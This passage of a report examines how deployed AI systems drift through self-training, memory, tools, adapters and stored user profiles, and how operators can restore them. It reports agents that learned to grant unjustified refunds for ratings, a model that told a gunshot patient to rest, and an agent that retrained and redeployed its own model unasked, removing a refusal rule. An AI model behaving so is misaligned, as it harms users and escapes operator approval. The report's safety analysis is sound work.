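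The models were not very safe to begin with. Two of the four were base models, which lack the later training that teaches a chat assistant to refuse. The results are therefore weaker evidence about commercial assistants, whose developers put much more work into refusals.

The self-made training data contained only ordinary coding problems, so an operator searching it for a harmful example to remove would not find one. To test whether the reward method was to blame, the researchers used conventional fine-tuning to train the same 7-billion-weight coding model on the correct solutions. The share of its answers that were safe fell further, to 52.25%.

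A second kind of self-training involved an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing. A tutor program used the agent's recent failures to set it harder exercises. On 140 risky tasks, the share that the agent completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Before training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it did so. It also stopped avoiding phishing websites. Its results improved on one of the ten types of task, but each type had only about 14 tasks.

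### Memory

The largest drop in refusals occurred without any change to the model's weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through 50 programming problems in three rounds and write down the strategies that succeeded. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion weights. They then sent the model 160 requests for malicious software, once without the notes and once with them.

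The model refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The attack success rate, the share of requests it fulfilled, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the notes, it neither refused nor fulfilled the remaining 25% (40 requests). Judging by the scoring rules, it probably wrote incomplete or irrelevant code for these.

The notes were about fixing bugs in legitimate software. One plausible explanation is that a prompt full of successful coding work makes the next request look like more legitimate work. But the researchers also changed the wording around the notes, telling the model to learn from past successes to help it complete the task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the longer prompt that contained them. Prompts clearly affect refusals, because another model, Qwen2.5-72B, refused 46.3% of these requests in one of the study's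 baseline tests and 36.3% in another.

Another experiment tested whether memory can teach an agent to please people at someone else's expense. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and customer ratings followed by a new request. In one, the record showed that refunds satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and explanations of company policy 2% of the time. When a customer then asked about the exchange policy, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro issued a refund. In a medical case, where past patients had resented unnecessary trips to hospital, Gemini told a person with a gunshot wound to the chest to rest and breathe steadily. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 told the patient to call an ambulance.

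With no records to consult, none of the seven models made an unsafe choice. In the one run for which the study gives counts, Gemini 2.5 Pro made unsafe choices in 39 of the 40 cases when it had the records, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 14. One weakness is that another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, though human experts disagreed with it on at most two cases per model. A bigger weakness is that the researchers wrote the misleading records themselves, so the cases show that a model will follow a bad memory, but not how often an agent would form one in normal work.

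In one simulation, a customer service agent learned from its own interactions. Qwen2.5-72B played both the agent and the customers over 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60, then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings and began to offer them regardless of what the customer had asked.

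The agent's prompt included the past success rate of each action, which may explain why the change was so abrupt. Suppose that explaining the policy has earned a high rating in 30 of 50 attempts, or 60%, and that the agent has never given an unjustified refund. If its first such refund earns a high rating, the success rate for refunds is 100%. The agent then has a reason to prefer refunds, and each further high rating strengthens it. Requiring ten attempts before an action's success rate counts would delay the switch but not prevent it, because customers do like refunds.

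This was one simulation with ten test requests at a time, so the timing of the collapse is uncertain. The simulated customers may also have been unrealistic. Shao and colleagues print the instructions for one, a drone buyer who gives a high score only if the seller lies about what the drone can do. The refund simulation presumably used other instructions, but if those were similarly one-sided, real customers would corrupt an agent more slowly.

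### Tools and workflows

Agents can also write small programs and save them for later. Shao and colleagues gave eight leading models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could save the tool it wrote. The second was similar but risky, such as unpacking an archive built to write files outside the intended folder. The agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the saved tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent left out a check when reusing a sound one.

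In one example, an agent wrote a tool that makes two folders identical and used it correctly. When someone later asked it to update a single settings file on a live system, it chose the same tool, which would have deleted every other settings file in the folder. As with Knight's old trading code, the tool's good record applied only to the job it had done before.

The researchers also made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked six models to turn each sample into a tool. No model refused more than 7.3% of the samples. The researchers told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference, which made the malicious parts easier to miss. This test measures how well an agent checks outside software, but it doesn't show a decline because it has no earlier, safer state for comparison.

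In the workflow test, a program tried different arrangements of steps for coding tasks over 20 rounds and kept the best one. The starting workflow had the model write one answer, while the winning workflow had it write three and used another step to choose among them. This raised accuracy on coding problems from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the share of requests for malicious software that the model refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

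The final step tended to choose the most complete answer, and a refusal is never the most complete. If the three attempts were independent and the last step always preferred code to a refusal, a refusal would survive only when all three attempts refused:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% observed. The match may be partly luck, because three answers from one model to the same request aren't really independent. But the mechanism needs no change in the model or its memory, so an operator who tested each part separately would find nothing wrong.

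### Gradual and sudden decline

Shao and colleagues tracked how safety declined during self-training by running Absolute Zero for 200 steps on two models and repeating the HarmBench test every ten steps. The share of safe answers drifted down throughout. They plot the results as a smoothed curve, which makes the trend easier to see but might hide small jumps.

When a model's safety declines gradually, it is not obvious which version to restore. If the 7-billion-weight coding model lost its 7 points evenly over 200 steps, its score would fall by only one or two of the 400 test requests every ten steps, which is as hard to detect as the slow fault imagined for Composer. Self-training also raised the model's score on a set of maths problems from 54.0% to 72.6%. A checkpoint from halfway through might have half of the gain and half of the loss. Only the starting version would have all of its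 original caution, but it would have none of the new skill. Whether the halfway version is acceptable depends on how much safety the operator will give up for better maths, which the operator should decide before training begins.

The service agent's sudden collapse is easier to deal with. Its operator could restore the memory from round 50 and lose at most ten rounds of experience, or find the refund in the log and delete it. Acting quickly matters, though, because by round 100 the memory would contain many later refunds with high ratings, and these would still support the same conclusion if the first were deleted.

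Ten test requests are also too few to certify the copy from round 50. An agent that mishandles one request in ten would pass all ten tests about 35% of the time, so the operator might restore a copy that had already begun to fail. Operators need frequent tests for sudden failures, so that the last good copy is recent, and large tests against a fixed version for gradual ones. An agent that learns in both its weights and its memory needs both kinds of test.

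### Repairs that only partly worked

The researchers tried to repair the agents while keeping what the agents had learned. For self-training, they trained the damaged model further on 1,000 pairs of examples showing safe answers. For memory, they told the agent that its notes were for reference only and that it must decide for itself. For the workflow, they added a safety instruction to the step that chooses among answers. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

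| What the test measured | Before learning | After learning | After repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training: safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory: refusals of malicious software | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory: unsafe choices in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow: refusals of malicious software | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

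The best result for self-training came where the loss was smallest. Asking models to check outside projects for danger helped more in absolute terms. It raised one model's refusals of the malicious samples from 7.3% to 69.0%, though the model still accepted almost a third of them.

Shao and colleagues did not test rollback as a repair, but because the coding agent's weights never changed, clearing its notes would restore the 99.4% refusal rate at once. It would also remove the skill stored in those notes, which had raised the number of programming problems the agent solved from 23 to 30 out of 50. Reminding the agent to treat its notes as reference kept all 30 but recovered little of its caution.

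Their advice for companies that deploy such agents includes marking known safe checkpoints, recording every change an agent makes to itself in a log that nobody can alter, testing each change before it goes live and practising the return to an earlier state. They didn't test these measures, which are close to what Amazon already does with ordinary software.

### Newer models, and agents that did not get worse

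The 2025 study used models that companies have since replaced. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. It comes from the same Shanghai laboratory and shares several authors with the 2025 study, so it is not an independent replication. The table compares older and newer models from the same families on the 40 memory cases.

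| Family | Unsafe choices with memory, 2025 study | Unsafe choices without memory, 2026 study | Unsafe choices with memory, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 14 | GPT-5.2: 4 | GPT-5.2: 25 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 23 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 39 | Gemini 3 Pro: 5 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Instruct: 30 | Qwen3-235B Thinking: 4 | Qwen3-235B Thinking: 27 |

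Ten of the 11 models got worse with memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe choice with or without it. Newer models weren't reliably safer, since GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5. The 2025 and 2026 results may not be fully comparable, because without memory no model made an unsafe choice in 2025, while ten of the 11 did so in 40% to 80% of the sales cases in 2026. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from the models, the cases or the scoring.

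Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases and accepted 86% of the malicious projects. A safety reminder cut its acceptance of malicious projects to 3% but did not change its rate of unsafe tool reuse. The reminder had very little effect on some other models, and Kimi K2 still accepted 87% of the malicious projects. A separate prompt for the memory cases also gave mixed results. It cut GPT-5.2's unsafe choices in the sales cases from 100% to 0% but left them at 100% in customer service. Two other models' unsafe choices in sales rose from 80% to 100%.

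In another test by the same team, learning did no harm. The team let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents. The agents used OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent's basic instructions in a file the agent can edit. The team then gave the file one agent had rewritten to agents running on four different models, and exposed them to 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. All four fell for fewer of these than they had with the original file. The weakest model's failures dropped from 16 to 10.

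Liu and colleagues attribute this to what the agents read, since many Moltbook posts discussed security. That is plausible, and it suggests that agents can become more cautious when their experience includes warnings. The test measured resistance to trickery, not whether agents still refused harmful requests from their own users, and it involved only one rewritten file.

The OpenClaw agents stored what they had learned in six places, including the instruction file, notes, logs, changed program code and saved skills. Restoring only the instruction file would leave the other five unchanged. The researchers tested only changes to that file because the other forms were hard to reproduce, and an operator trying to save the full agent state could have the same difficulty.

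### An agent that replaced its own model

In all of these experiments, people set up the learning and kept the starting version for comparison. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security problems, studied an agent that changed its own weights without being asked. It published the study, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, on 16 September 2026.

Irregular ran a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained on the same open model, with both loading their weights from one checkpoint. The application translated plain English into a query language that Irregular had invented, so the model couldn't have seen it before, and at first the application got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries. The agent had access to the application's code, the weights, training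 tools and the means to deploy a new model, though the request mentioned none of these.

The agent decided the model was the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. The agent ran on the same checkpoint, so its future sessions would also use the new weights.

Irregular's summary describes in relative terms how often agents proposed training. They did so more often when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less often when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at it, but were less reliable at completing the whole update. The test environment was deliberately permissive, and many companies don't let a coding agent replace a live model.

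Irregular ran two further tests for side effects. In the first, it put six invented pieces of private information where they would enter the training data, and the retrained model could reproduce three of them, including a fake home address, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*. In the second, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent retrained the model again and the refusals stopped. The agent was arguably following instructions, since the complaint was about refusals, and the rule was a business preference unrelated to safety. But the same method would work on a safety rule, and the change would apply to every service that used the model.

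Irregular doesn't state in its summary whether the original weights survived. The base model was one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, according to TechRadar, so anyone could download it again, but the version trained to refuse questions about competitors existed only at Irregular. A company with a customised model like this would lose it if the agent overwrote the original weights and nobody had a copy elsewhere. A backup offers little protection if the agent can write to the folder that holds it.

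The company would also have to notice that its model had changed. The agent made the change during a routine repair, so staff had no release to look up when another service began to malfunction weeks later. Comparing the old and new weights would show that they differ, but the size of the difference is a poor guide to its effect. The Rio Times describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

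Restoring the original model would bring back the wrong answers that prompted the repair, and the agent might retrain the model again after the next complaint. To address this, Irregular recommends that operators decide explicitly whether an agent may modify a model at all, and that they evaluate and approve any modified model before it goes into service. Training and deploying a model may each be normal engineering work, so an agent permitted to do both can make a lasting change that nobody approved.

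## Fine-tuned versions for each customer

Irregular's agent retrained one model for one application. A cloud provider may have thousands of business customers that each want a model that uses their terminology and follows their procedures. Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage* (2026) argues for such customisation because every organisation can now use the same frontier models, so a firm stands out only through its own data, expertise and feedback. But each customised model is another version that someone may have to restore.

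### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so the provider has to store and run a complete copy of the model for each customer. *LoRA* (2021) called this prohibitively expensive for a model as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), now a popular way to make adapters.

A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to correct it. The model then uses

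W + BA

in place of W. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, which are the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as an example. The product BA is as large as W, but the numbers to train are far fewer:

W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

B and A together: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

That is 0.39% as many. The correction is less flexible, because A reduces the 4,096 numbers that enter the matrix to 8 and B expands them back to 4,096, so it can act in only eight independent directions. This is often enough. *LoRA* matched or beat full fine-tuning on several models, and on GPT-3 it cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000. A customer's adapter consists of all the thin matrices trained for that customer.

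One server can work for many customers because the large matrix is the same for all of them. When customer c sends an input x, the server computes

Wx + B_c(A_c x)

The serving system keeps the base model's weights W in memory permanently and loads a customer's adapter, the small matrices B_c and A_c, when that customer's request arrives. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. Microsoft says that LoRA trains about 1% of the weights in one open model, and at that rate an adapter here would take up 2 gigabytes. Adapters for 2,000 customers would take up 4 terabytes, compared with 400 terabytes for 2,000 full copies.

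An operator can also add BA to W permanently, as *DAgent* (2025) explains. This saves a little arithmetic on each request, but it produces a full-sized model for one customer, and the operator can no longer unload the adapter.

### Testing 24,000 adapters a year

When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025, it had one earlier model to restore. A provider with customer adapters has a different known good version for each customer. Suppose it finds in June that a bug in its training software has damaged every adapter trained since 1 March. It has to restore each customer's last adapter from before that date, so it needs a record of that adapter, the base model underneath it, the training data and the test results.

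If 2,000 customers retrain once a month, the provider accumulates

2,000 × 12 = 24,000 adapters a year

and at 50 dollars for a safety test on each, testing costs

24,000 × 50 = 1.2 million dollars a year

These figures are invented. The total is less alarming per customer, at 600 dollars a year, which a large firm would hardly notice. But a 50-dollar test can't establish much.

If the provider tests each adapter on 400 dangerous requests, and the base model is known to answer 70% of them safely, an adapter that is just as safe will score more than 5.3 points lower about one time in a hundred by chance alone. If the provider rejects every adapter that falls below that line, it will reject about 240 harmless ones a year, and someone will have to investigate roughly one every working day. An adapter that has lost five points will still pass slightly more than half the time. A larger test would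 reduce both kinds of error but cost more.

Customers also need to know more than whether an adapter is safe. In *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations*, a post on a Microsoft site, Jaloza (2026) argues that fixed sets of questions with reference answers cover only some of what an agent may produce. She recommends reusable scoring criteria that experts in the customer's field refine over time. If an expert spent one hour on each of the 24,000 adapters, the work would occupy about 13 full-time staff for a year.

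Customers can create even more versions by combining adapters. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that mix several adapters to handle new tasks. If a customer can switch on any combination of ten adapters, there are 1,023 possible mixtures, and adjusting the strength of each adapter creates more.

### When the base model changes or retires

An adapter is a correction to particular weights. Suppose a task needs a weight to be 5 and the base model has it at 3, so training produces a correction of +2. The provider then releases a new base model, which has learned some of the same skill and has this weight at 4.5. The old adapter raises the weight to 6.5, which is further from 5 than it was without the adapter. If the new model's matrices have different dimensions, the adapter won't load.

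The same thing happens when the provider reverts to an earlier base model. If it moves from base model 1 to base model 2 in July and reverts in September, the adapters customers trained in July and August no longer fit. Each customer has to return to its June adapter, if the provider kept it, and retrain on any data it collected over the summer.

Retirement is worse for the customer because no matching base model remains. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base models. Those built on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini stop working on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave notice on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. Its general policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, with exceptions for safety and compliance. OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter notice.

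OpenAI is also closing the service that makes these versions. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing ones can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027, eight days before the GPT-4.1 versions shut down. OpenAI told developers by e-mail that it was "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform", according to a copy that a user posted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini was wasted.

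Customers lose some of their fine-tuning work when OpenAI retires GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't release the model's weights and the customer's changes can't run without them. A customer can use its training data to tune another model elsewhere, but must then test the new version from scratch. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would also close its tool for storing and running evaluations, along with its store of reusable prompts, on 30 November. A customer that relied on all three services had to move its tests and instructions by the end of November and its model by mid-January. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

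The suggested replacements are ordinary base models. For tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, which were due to stop on 23 October 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.4 nano. By October OpenAI had scheduled GPT-5.4 nano for retirement too, on 1 April 2027.

Microsoft, which sells access to many of the same models through its cloud service, treats tuned versions differently. It used to retire them with their base models but now lets them run for another year. According to the company blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), hundreds of customers had used tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the service by February 2026. The Microsoft dates below come from its June 2026 schedule.

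| Model | OpenAI: base and tuned versions end | Microsoft: base model ends | Microsoft: tuned versions end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 16 October 2027 |

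A customer who wants to keep a version indefinitely can tune an open model, whose weights anyone may download. Microsoft lets customers run their own tuned versions of such models on its service. It retires hosted copies of open models too, but a customer who has saved the base weights and the adapter can move them to another host.

### Safe base models and unsafe combinations

An adapter can also unintentionally weaken the safeguards of the model it sits on. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can do this even when the training data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with 7 billion weights each, using school maths problems, film reviews labelled by sentiment, and computer code. Attacks succeeded more often after tuning on this harmless data, and more often still when the data also included harmful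 examples.

For comparison, when Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on correct solutions, its share of safe answers fell by about 18 percentage points. A test of 400 requests would easily detect a drop that large. All of these models are small and open, though, so the figures may overstate the danger for customers of commercial providers. Providers can also screen requests and answers with separate software, which an adapter doesn't change.

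*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) brings together several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that starts with "I can't help" will usually go on to refuse, but a model tuned on thousands of examples that start directly with the solution becomes less likely to start that way. Another is that safety depends on a small fraction of the weights, which a customer's training can disturb by accident. A third is that the original training used far more text than the safety training, so further tuning quickly pulls the model back towards its earlier habits.

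None of these mechanisms requires harmful training examples. Providers can filter out openly harmful data, but the samples that cause this kind of damage look harmless and pass the filters. Clean data and a safe base model therefore don't guarantee a safe result, so a provider has to test the base model and adapter together. Microsoft does some of this testing. If a customer pauses a training job, the checkpoint becomes available only after a safety evaluation (NandiniMuralidharan, 2025, *Azure Open-AI Fine-Tuning API Updates*).

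Further training may repair only part of the damage. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that reads images and text and was tuned with an adapter on a narrow dataset. Asked an ordinary question about a picture, the model described a skydiving scene that wasn't there, and an AI judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After more tuning on harmless examples, the model's answer scored 55, but it was judgemental and relied on stereotypes. Two answers can't show how often either fault occurs, but the researchers conclude that the extra training recovers some of the lost alignment and leaves some of the harmful behaviour in place, whereas unloading the adapter would restore the original model exactly.

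### Microsoft's improvement loop and Cursor's plan

In November 2026 Microsoft added tools to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, that encourage customers to make new versions continually. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, describes a four-step loop in which the customer defines a good answer, finds a recurring failure in the records of live use, tests a possible fix, and compares the result with the version in service. A program called Agent Optimizer, still in preview in November, proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026). Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that customers can also train supported models on their own data by reinforcement learning while Microsoft supplies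 the computing power.

Agent Optimizer never changes a live agent automatically, so each new version has a date and a person who approved it. This is an advantage over an agent that rewrites its own memory during use.

In this loop, each version a customer releases becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so a slow decline can pass every test, as it could with Composer's frequent releases. A customer can prevent this by also comparing each new version with the first one it approved. It should save the instructions and skills along with the model, since the loop can change all three.

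Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes another product, in private preview since June, and promises that its models, skills and surrounding software will keep improving with each interaction and never leave the customer's own protected systems. The company says that tuning raised the completion rate for tasks in its human resources department from 13% to 87%, but gives no matching figure for safety. The system may try several general and tuned models before it replies to a request, so a customer would need last month's version of each to reproduce last month's behaviour.

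Cursor's plan for models tailored to organisations is much less definite. Jackson and colleagues wrote only that the company was exploring ways to do it, and gave no product or date. They argue that live training suits this because the model learns from the people who will use it. A shortage of feedback may be an obstacle, since they also say that the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches. If all of Cursor's users together filled one batch in five hours, an organisation with a thousandth of the traffic would need 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Unless Cursor found a method that needs less data, such a model would change slowly, and Cursor would have plenty of time to test each version.

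### Switching one adapter off

Some rollbacks are easier with separate adapters than with a single shared model. If one customer's adapter starts producing bad answers, the provider can stop loading it without affecting the other 1,999 customers. The base weights never changed, so they need no repair. A fault like the one in the GPT-4o update, which reached everyone who used the model, would affect only one firm if it occurred in an adapter.

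A version tuned for one firm can still have many users. EY, an accounting firm that is using Frontier Tuning, plans to give a tuned advisory agent to 75,000 tax professionals. Adapters also don't help with a fault in the base model, which every customer has at the same time.

After an adapter is removed, the customer also has to be able to work with the plain model. Once an adapter has learned a firm's product codes and report format, the firm can often shorten its instructions, and those shorter instructions leave out information the plain model needs. Going back to the previous adapter is usually less disruptive than running without one, provided that both were trained on the same base model.

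Sometimes a customer can't fall back on the untuned model because it has been retired. On Microsoft's June schedule, the untuned GPT-4.1 left service in October 2026, and requests to a retired model return the error "410 Gone". Customers can keep using their tuned versions until October 2027, but if one goes wrong, they can't go back to the untuned model. They can restore an earlier tuned version, if they have one, or move to a different model.

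## Assistants with persistent memory of their users

ChatGPT and its rivals also become different for each customer, but through stored text instead of adapters. Everyone gets the same weights, and the software adds notes about the person to the prompt. People can read, edit and delete text, so memory looks like the easiest layer to repair when an entry exists in one place and nothing else has drawn on it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative relied on text being editable when it contrasted deleting a bad document from memory with removing a pattern from weights. But the big assistants keep the same information in several places and keep rewriting it, so the contrast may not hold for them.

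### How stored text shapes an answer

When a user sends a request q, the assistant computes

answer = F_W(C, R(M, q), q)

F_W is the model with weights W, C is its standing instructions, and R is a search that picks the entries in memory M that look relevant to the request q. A common search method converts each entry and the request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the entries whose numbers are closest to the request's. The model receives the chosen entries as extra text. An entry affects an answer only when the search picks it, so a bad entry can sit in memory for months before it does any harm.

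An assistant's persistent memory usually mixes several kinds of text. Saved facts are short statements such as "Teaches chemistry". A summary is a profile that software compiles from many conversations and rewrites from time to time. Old chats may stay searchable in full, and agents that carry out tasks may keep files of instructions for themselves.

In early systems, developers fixed the rules for what to store. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift to systems in which the model decides when to add, update or delete an entry, sometimes after being trained to do so with reinforcement learning. The paper's argument is conceptual, but the concern it raises is reasonable. An agent that rewrites its own memory can make an error part of the archive, whereas a search of a fixed archive may return the wrong document once.

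### What ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Muse keep

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, it depended on strong cues, such as a user asking ChatGPT to remember something, and the facts went out of date. OpenAI then added "dreaming", a background process that draws on many conversations without being asked, and released a more capable version in June 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the reasons as problems with staleness and correctness, and the difficulty of running memory for hundreds of millions of people over several years.

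ChatGPT now writes a summary of each user and revises it as time passes, so that it doesn't refer to last month's holiday as upcoming. It can also draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

Claude used to compile a summary of a user's chats and update it every 24 hours, and some business customers still have that version. Claude now saves separate topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, so if a user mentions a new deadline, Claude can use it in the next chat. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reported that on 25 August 2026 Anthropic extended this memory to Cowork, its tool for handing Claude longer tasks. Claude doesn't save information about health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the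 user opts in.

Gemini keeps facts that people ask it to save, and it can refer to their past chats. By March 2026, Google had also connected it to the Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history of paying adults in the United States.

Meta's Muse, a personal agent launched in September 2026, gives each user a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre that holds both the agent and the user's data. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can act on a detail the user mentioned only once, such as a friend's diet. In October, Meta added "Active Memory" with the Muse Wonder model. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (Meta, 2026) defines this as carrying what matters across conversations and bringing back what is relevant to the task.

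Meta measured this ability with its own test, MemoryBench, and reported that Muse Wonder beat three rival models. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier »* describes conversations of 64,000 to 100,000 tokens containing distractions and details that contradict or update earlier ones. Another language model grades the answers. The longest conversations are only about the length of a novel, so the test gives little evidence of how well a model uses notes that software has rewritten for months.

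The table lists the controls that the companies describe. Others may exist, particularly for Muse, and some depend on the customer's plan.

| Assistant | Removing one item | Clearing everything | Going back to an earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats, files and apps, each separately | "Delete and turn off memory", which leaves past chats in place | Version history for saved memories |
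| Claude | Delete or edit a topic, or ask Claude to forget it | "Reset memory", which is permanent | Paste in a copy exported earlier |
| Gemini | Delete saved information; for anything else, delete the chats and disconnect the app | No single control named | No control named |
| Muse | Tell it to "forget" | No control named | No control named |

Only ChatGPT's version history is a full rollback, since it lets a user restore saved memories from an earlier date. It covers the explicit list of facts, but OpenAI doesn't mention an equivalent for the summary, the form of memory it now favours.

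Claude's users have to make their own copies of its memory. When Anthropic moved them to the new memory design, it let anyone who thought something was missing export the old memory and paste the missing part back in. That option ended on 9 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Pasting is also inexact, because Claude selects what to save from the text.

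The owner of a Claude business account can't view or edit an employee's memories, and Anthropic doesn't log individual edits. If a mistaken instruction has spread to the memories of 500 employees, the owner can either ask each of them to look for it or switch memory off for the whole company, which permanently deletes every entry. Administrators can export memory with other company data, so a firm could keep copies.

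### A wrong note, from March to September

Suppose Hannah, a chemistry teacher, uses an assistant whose memory combines saved facts with a summary that the software revises. Her sister, also a teacher, is resigning.

| Month | What happens | What the summary now contains |
|---|---|---|
| March | Hannah pastes in her sister's letter, which begins "I am leaving my post in July", and asks for better wording | Is leaving her teaching job in July |
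| April | The software merges this with other notes about Hannah | Teacher changing careers; income will fall from July |
| May | Hannah asks what rent she can afford, and the assistant suggests a low figure without explaining why | The same, plus: looking for a cheap flat |
| June | The company replaces the model | Unchanged |
| August | The software brings the summary up to date | Left teaching in July; on a reduced income; looking for a cheap flat |
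| September | Hannah asks for a lesson plan and gets one for private tutoring. She finds "Left teaching in July" and deletes it | On a reduced income; looking for a cheap flat |

In May, Hannah had no reason to suspect an error. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources of an answer below it, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the response. The new model in June had no effect on the error because the error was never in the weights. In August, a useful feature made the error worse. It updated the tense because July had passed, which turned a false forecast into a false statement about Hannah's past.

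### Why deleting the entry may not be enough

In September Hannah deletes a single sentence, which is as easy as the Initiative suggested. The two conclusions the software drew from it remain, so the assistant will keep recommending cheap flats. The March chat with the sister's letter also remains, so the software could read it again and save the same mistake.

OpenAI tells users who want to remove information from ChatGPT to delete both the saved memory and the chat where the information first appeared, then to check the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. Even after a user clears the whole memory, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats if the user later turns memory back on. Google says Gemini may still find information from a connected app in old chats if a user only disconnects the app, or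 in the app itself if the user only deletes the chats.

How well a deletion works also depends on how the software makes its summary. Let h_1, h_2 and so on be a user's chats and s the summarising step. The software can build each summary from the previous one,

M_k = s(M_{k−1}, h_k)

or build it afresh from all the chats,

M_k = s(h_1, h_2, …, h_k)

Deleting the March chat h_1 changes nothing under the running method, because its content has already passed into every later summary. Under the fresh method, the next summary leaves that content out, but some of the error may return because the May chat shows Hannah looking at cheap flats.

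Claude's two memory designs differ in a similar way. Under the old one, deleting a conversation removed it from the summary within a day. Under the new one, users can find and correct a wrong topic more easily, but memories from a conversation remain after it is deleted, until the user deletes them individually.

The running method also loses accuracy by itself, which Lam and colleagues call semantic drift. If each rewrite preserves a given detail with a probability of 99%, the chance that the detail is still right after 90 daily rewrites is

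0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The 99% figure is hypothetical, but errors compound this way whenever the software summarises its own summaries. Rebuilding the summary from the original chats avoids this but requires rereading more text each time.

Some designers hope that old errors will fade. Lam and colleagues cite a formula that gives a memory the weight

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

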